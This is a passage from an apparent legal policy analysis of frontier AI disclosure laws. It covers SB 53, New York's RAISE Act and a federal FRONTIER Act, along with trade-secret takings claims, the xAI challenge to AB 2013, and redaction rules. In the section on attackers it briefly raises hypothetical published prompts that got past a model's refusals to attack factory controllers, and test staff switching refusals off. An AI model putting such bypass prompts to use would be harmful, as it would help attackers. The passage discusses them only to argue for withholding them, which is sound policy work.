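The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind judges in New York or Illinois. The federal appeals court that covers New York has been more willing to uphold disclosure requirements. In 2001 it upheld a Vermont law that made manufacturers label lamps containing mercury, and it applied *Zauderer* even though the law aimed to reduce pollution rather than prevent deception. In 2006 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois struck down a state law that made shops put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because the sticker expressed a subjective opinion.

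A challenge to the federal FRONTIER Act could begin in Washington, D.C., where in 2015 the appeals court struck down part of a federal rule on minerals from in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The rule required companies to state that some of their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", and the judges objected to making them use a morally loaded label. The act's duty to report assessments of "catastrophic risk" might face a similar objection, but a duty to report scores would not.

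A lawsuit can also use up the time meant for evaluating a temporary law. The Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 in November 2025, six weeks before the first reports were due, and no company has had to file one since. With a three-year sunset clause running from the governor's signature, the law would have expired in October 2026 before any report was required. Frazier's proposal to start the sunset period when enforcement begins would help, but a court can still suspend a law after that. The sunset period should therefore pause while an injunction is in effect.

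## Trade secrets, security and what developers may withhold

A developer that loses a free speech challenge can still argue that publishing its test results would destroy a trade secret or help an attacker. The trade secret argument has a constitutional basis, because the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In most states, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A company that has to publish a trade secret can still use the information, but the information loses most of its value.

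### When publication takes property

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, challenged a federal law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publicly release much of the health and safety data companies submitted to register their products. The agency could also rely on that data when judging rivals' applications. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto's trade secrets were property, then considered what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch of data.

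| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing that promised confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the agency had to protect them | Yes |
| After September 1978 | The agency could use and release the data | No, because Monsanto knew the terms and wanted the registration |

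The Court refused to block the law because Monsanto could claim compensation. A developer that won a similar claim might therefore receive money and still have to publish.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) went further in protecting companies. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and planned to publish the lists. The federal appeals court in Boston struck down the rule, even though the state had never promised confidentiality. The lead opinion found that the companies could reasonably expect formulas they had long guarded to stay secret. It found no bargain like the one in *Monsanto*, because the companies received only permission to keep selling a legal product. It also doubted that publishing every ingredient would do much for public health.

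In a 2015 case about raisin growers who had to give the government part of their crop, the Supreme Court said that selling produce is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property. The Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, and a state would argue that an AI model that might help someone make a weapon is closer to a pesticide.

### Are safety test results trade secrets?

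A test score is probably not a trade secret, because a rival that learns a model scored 36% on a biological test can't use the number to build a better model. The test itself is more likely to be one, since a company may have paid biologists for months to write the questions, and a competitor could reuse them for free.

Under *Monsanto*, it also matters what developers know in advance. A developer subject to California's SB 53 knows before it runs a test that it will have to publish a summary, so it can hardly claim that it expected complete secrecy. But the act exempts the developer's incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. If legislators repealed that exemption in 2029, or a sunset clause ended it along with the rest of the law, and California then posted reports from 2027, the state would be in the same position as the federal agency with Monsanto's data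 from the 1970s. It might have to pay for any trade secrets in the reports. Legislators could avoid this by stating from the start that reports will become public after, say, three years, except for anything still dangerous to release.

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, which removes most of the basis for a takings claim against the law. A developer bringing such a claim would have to explain why it could not have redacted the information.

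### xAI's takings claim

AB 2013, California's training data law, has no exception for trade secrets. In its motion against the law, xAI called it a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that xAI said rivals could copy its training strategy if it revealed the sources and sizes of its datasets and how it cleaned them.

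Judge Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets. But he found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract", Mondaq reports, because the company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". If every developer trains on the same public web pages, a company reveals no secret by saying so. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance reveals trade secrets.

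A specific claim might do better. Suppose xAI had paid $3 million for the archive of a defunct engineering journal, and no competitor knew the archive was for sale. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, so xAI's summary could lead rivals to the seller. xAI could describe the purchase to the judge in a sealed filing and identify the exact line of the summary that would reveal it.

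According to Mondaq, the law's retroactive reach may also help xAI. AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022, but Newsom signed it in September 2024, so developers made some of their investments without knowing they would have to disclose anything. *Monsanto* only partly supports this argument, since the company lost on the data it submitted before any promise of confidentiality. But Monsanto had chosen to give that data to the government, while xAI had not disclosed its data. The argument seems reasonable for the earliest versions of Grok, but not for anything xAI has trained since the law passed.

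### What an attacker could learn

Some test results would be dangerous to publish even if they had no commercial value. Suppose a developer reported that its model had broken into a named brand of factory controller in four of 20 attempts, and published the prompts that got past the model's refusals. A criminal would learn which model to use, what to type and what to attack.

California's legislators gave a similar reason for keeping some filings confidential. The state constitution requires them to justify any new limit on public access to official records. The findings in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) state that publishing incident reports, internal-use assessments or employees' reports could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

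Most of the danger in disclosure comes from revealing prompts, methods for getting around safeguards and weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed. A score alone gives an attacker much less. Someone planning an attack might choose the model with the highest hacking score, but developers already advertise what their models can do.

Lawmakers can require developers to publish one version of a disclosure, give an agency a confidential version and give outside auditors full access. This weakens the argument that mandatory disclosure is a taking of property, because a trade secret that a company shares in confidence is still a secret.

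### The redaction rules

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has one set of redaction rules for what developers publish themselves, including compliance audits, and a stricter set for the reports of independent verification organizations (IVOs). SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share a third set.

| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, developers' publications | FRONTIER Act, IVO reports |
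|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security, personal privacy |
| How strong the reason must be | "Necessary" | Not stated | "Reasonably necessary" |
| Published explanation | Yes, as far as is safe | Yes | Yes |
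| Time the full text must be kept | Five years | Five years from publication; audit reports for as long as the developer has a frontier model in use, plus five years | Five years from the assessment |
| Full copy for the agency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Review of excessive redactions | None | None | Within 30 days of a request |
| Express exemption from public-records requests | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | None | Yes |

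A developer covered by the FRONTIER Act that removes information from a transparency report must say in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, keep the removed information for five years, and send the Under Secretary for AI Security a complete copy of the report. The Under Secretary can write rules on what counts as an adequate explanation.

The "risk-prevention mechanisms" ground is the easiest to abuse because it could cover almost any description of a safeguard. A developer whose content filter missed a third of dangerous requests could withhold that figure by claiming it reveals how the filter works. The bill's rule for developers' own publications also doesn't require redactions to be necessary. Congress should apply the stricter wording from the rule on IVO reports to those publications too.

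The bill also lets officials challenge redactions in IVO reports only. The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can ask for a review. The Under Secretary has 30 days to decide whether the redaction was proper and can read the full text in private. The bill doesn't specify what a developer must do if it loses, but a developer that left an improper redaction in place would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Researchers and journalists, who are the most likely to notice a suspicious redaction, can't ask for a review.

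The exemption from freedom of information requests is also narrow. It covers material the Under Secretary receives under the section on IVOs, but not the complete copies of developers' own reports or critical safety incident reports. To withhold those, the government would have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers commercial information at least where its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to protect it. A complete test report would probably qualify. An account of how a model injured someone is less obviously commercial, so Congress should add an express exemption for the dangerous parts of incident reports.

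The bill contradicts itself on whether the Under Secretary receives unredacted compliance audit reports. One paragraph requires a developer to send the Under Secretary a complete copy of anything it publishes with redactions, which would include the audit report. Another limits the Under Secretary and the US attorney general to the redacted version.

### What California and New York leave out

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use almost identical wording on redactions, and neither requires a developer to send the state an unredacted copy. If California officials suspected that a company had redacted a bad result, the attorney general would have to investigate to find out.

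New York's legislature originally gave officials more access. Under the bill it passed in June 2025, the state attorney general and the homeland security division could see a developer's unredacted safety plan on request, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this with California's rule. The original bill also required developers to keep the full plan until five years after the model went out of use. Under the amended law, a company that publishes a redacted report in 2028 could presumably delete the redacted material in 2033, even if customers still use the model.

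When New York's new office passes a report to another government body, the copy is also exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

Martinez (2025) points out that SB 53's right to redact applies only to documents that a developer publishes. She argues that the act's disclosure duties strain developers' confidentiality agreements with the outside firms that license data and tests to them. This seems a small problem for confidential filings, because they contain only summaries and short statements and because such agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires.

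SB 53's wording on published documents could cause trouble because it lets a developer protect "the frontier developer's trade secrets" but not those of an outside firm that wrote a test the developer used. To withhold that firm's secrets, the developer would need another ground, such as public safety or a law against disclosing other companies' secrets. The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act's rule for developers' publications have the same gap. Legislators could close it by also protecting contractors' trade secrets.

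### One biological test, three audiences

Suppose the company whose model scored 36% on a biological test, below its own threshold of 44%, got that score because 18 of 50 volunteers using the model produced a workable plan. Another 50 volunteers had only a search engine, and 11 of them succeeded. Staff switched off the model's refusals for the test and gave the volunteers using it 30 sample prompts to start from.

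The table assumes that the FRONTIER Act is in force, that the company is large enough to need an IVO, and that it writes a full report before redacting what it reasonably can.

| Item | Public | Under Secretary | IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 36%, compared with 22% for the search engine | The same | Also the volunteers' plans |
| Threshold | 44% | The same | Also the records of how the company chose it |
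| Method | 50 volunteers in each group, with refusals off | Also how staff switched the refusals off | Also the test logs and interviews with staff |
| Sample prompts | Withheld, with a note citing public safety | Full text | Full text, with the model available for checking them |

Publishing the number of volunteers is harmless and changes how a reader should understand the score. If the true success rate were 44%, a test with 50 people would produce a score of 36% or lower about one time in six. A reader who knows this would be less reassured by the gap between 36 and 44 than one who saw only the percentages. The company could run the test again with 200 people.

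The prompts are the most dangerous item to publish, but an assessor needs them because, if they were badly written, the volunteers may have got little help from a model that could have given much more. The public has to trust the IVO's judgment of the prompts, so it matters who chooses and pays the IVO. A compliance auditor would also be entitled to see the prompts, but its job is to check whether the company ran the test it had promised.

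In California today, and in New York from January, the public might get much less than the table shows, because the company could try to summarise the whole test in one sentence. It would then have no redactions to explain. The Future of Privacy Forum lists testing disclosure among the requirements of the vetoed SB 1047 that legislators left out of SB 53.

Developers could also avoid disclosure under the FRONTIER Act by writing very little in the first place. The "unredacted copy" sent to the Under Secretary contains only what the company wrote before redacting, which could be a single sentence. The Under Secretary could request the materials behind an IVO's report on a very large developer, but the bill gives no similar power over other large developers. The redaction rules will therefore have little effect unless lawmakers also specify what a report must contain.

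### Would companies hide whatever embarrasses them?

None of these laws allows a developer to withhold a result because it is embarrassing, but a company can usually give a more acceptable reason. Nobody seems to have published a count of the redactions in reports under SB 53, so it is hard to say how often this happens. A count would also miss results that a developer left out entirely.

Chemical regulation provides some indirect evidence. Companies that want to sell a new chemical in the United States must notify the Environmental Protection Agency, and they can mark information in the notice as confidential. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that, according to agency officials, about 95% of these notices contained at least one such claim. Many of the claims were probably justified, since a new chemical's formula is often a real trade secret. But companies had little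 reason to limit such claims at the time, because the agency rarely challenged them.

Publishing too much can do more lasting harm than publishing too little, because an agency can order a developer to restore a wrongly removed score, but nobody can withdraw a working attack prompt from the internet. This is a good reason to let developers redact prompts and unfixed weaknesses without asking permission first. Scores, thresholds and the number of participants help attackers very little, so lawmakers could bar developers from redacting them.

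Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. Companies now have to justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, and the Environmental Protection Agency must review at least a quarter of the claims. Protection generally ends after ten years unless the company renews it, which gives most claims a sunset clause.

Frontier AI laws could make secrecy claims expire after a short period, such as two years. A developer that withheld its biological prompts and the design of a hacking test in October 2028 would have to publish both in October 2030 or justify keeping them secret. It would probably renew the claim for the prompts, because they might still work on other models. The hacking test would by then be too easy for new models, and its design would be worth little to a competitor. Because developers would know about the two-year limit before they wrote their reports,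 they would have a weak takings claim under *Monsanto* when it ran out.
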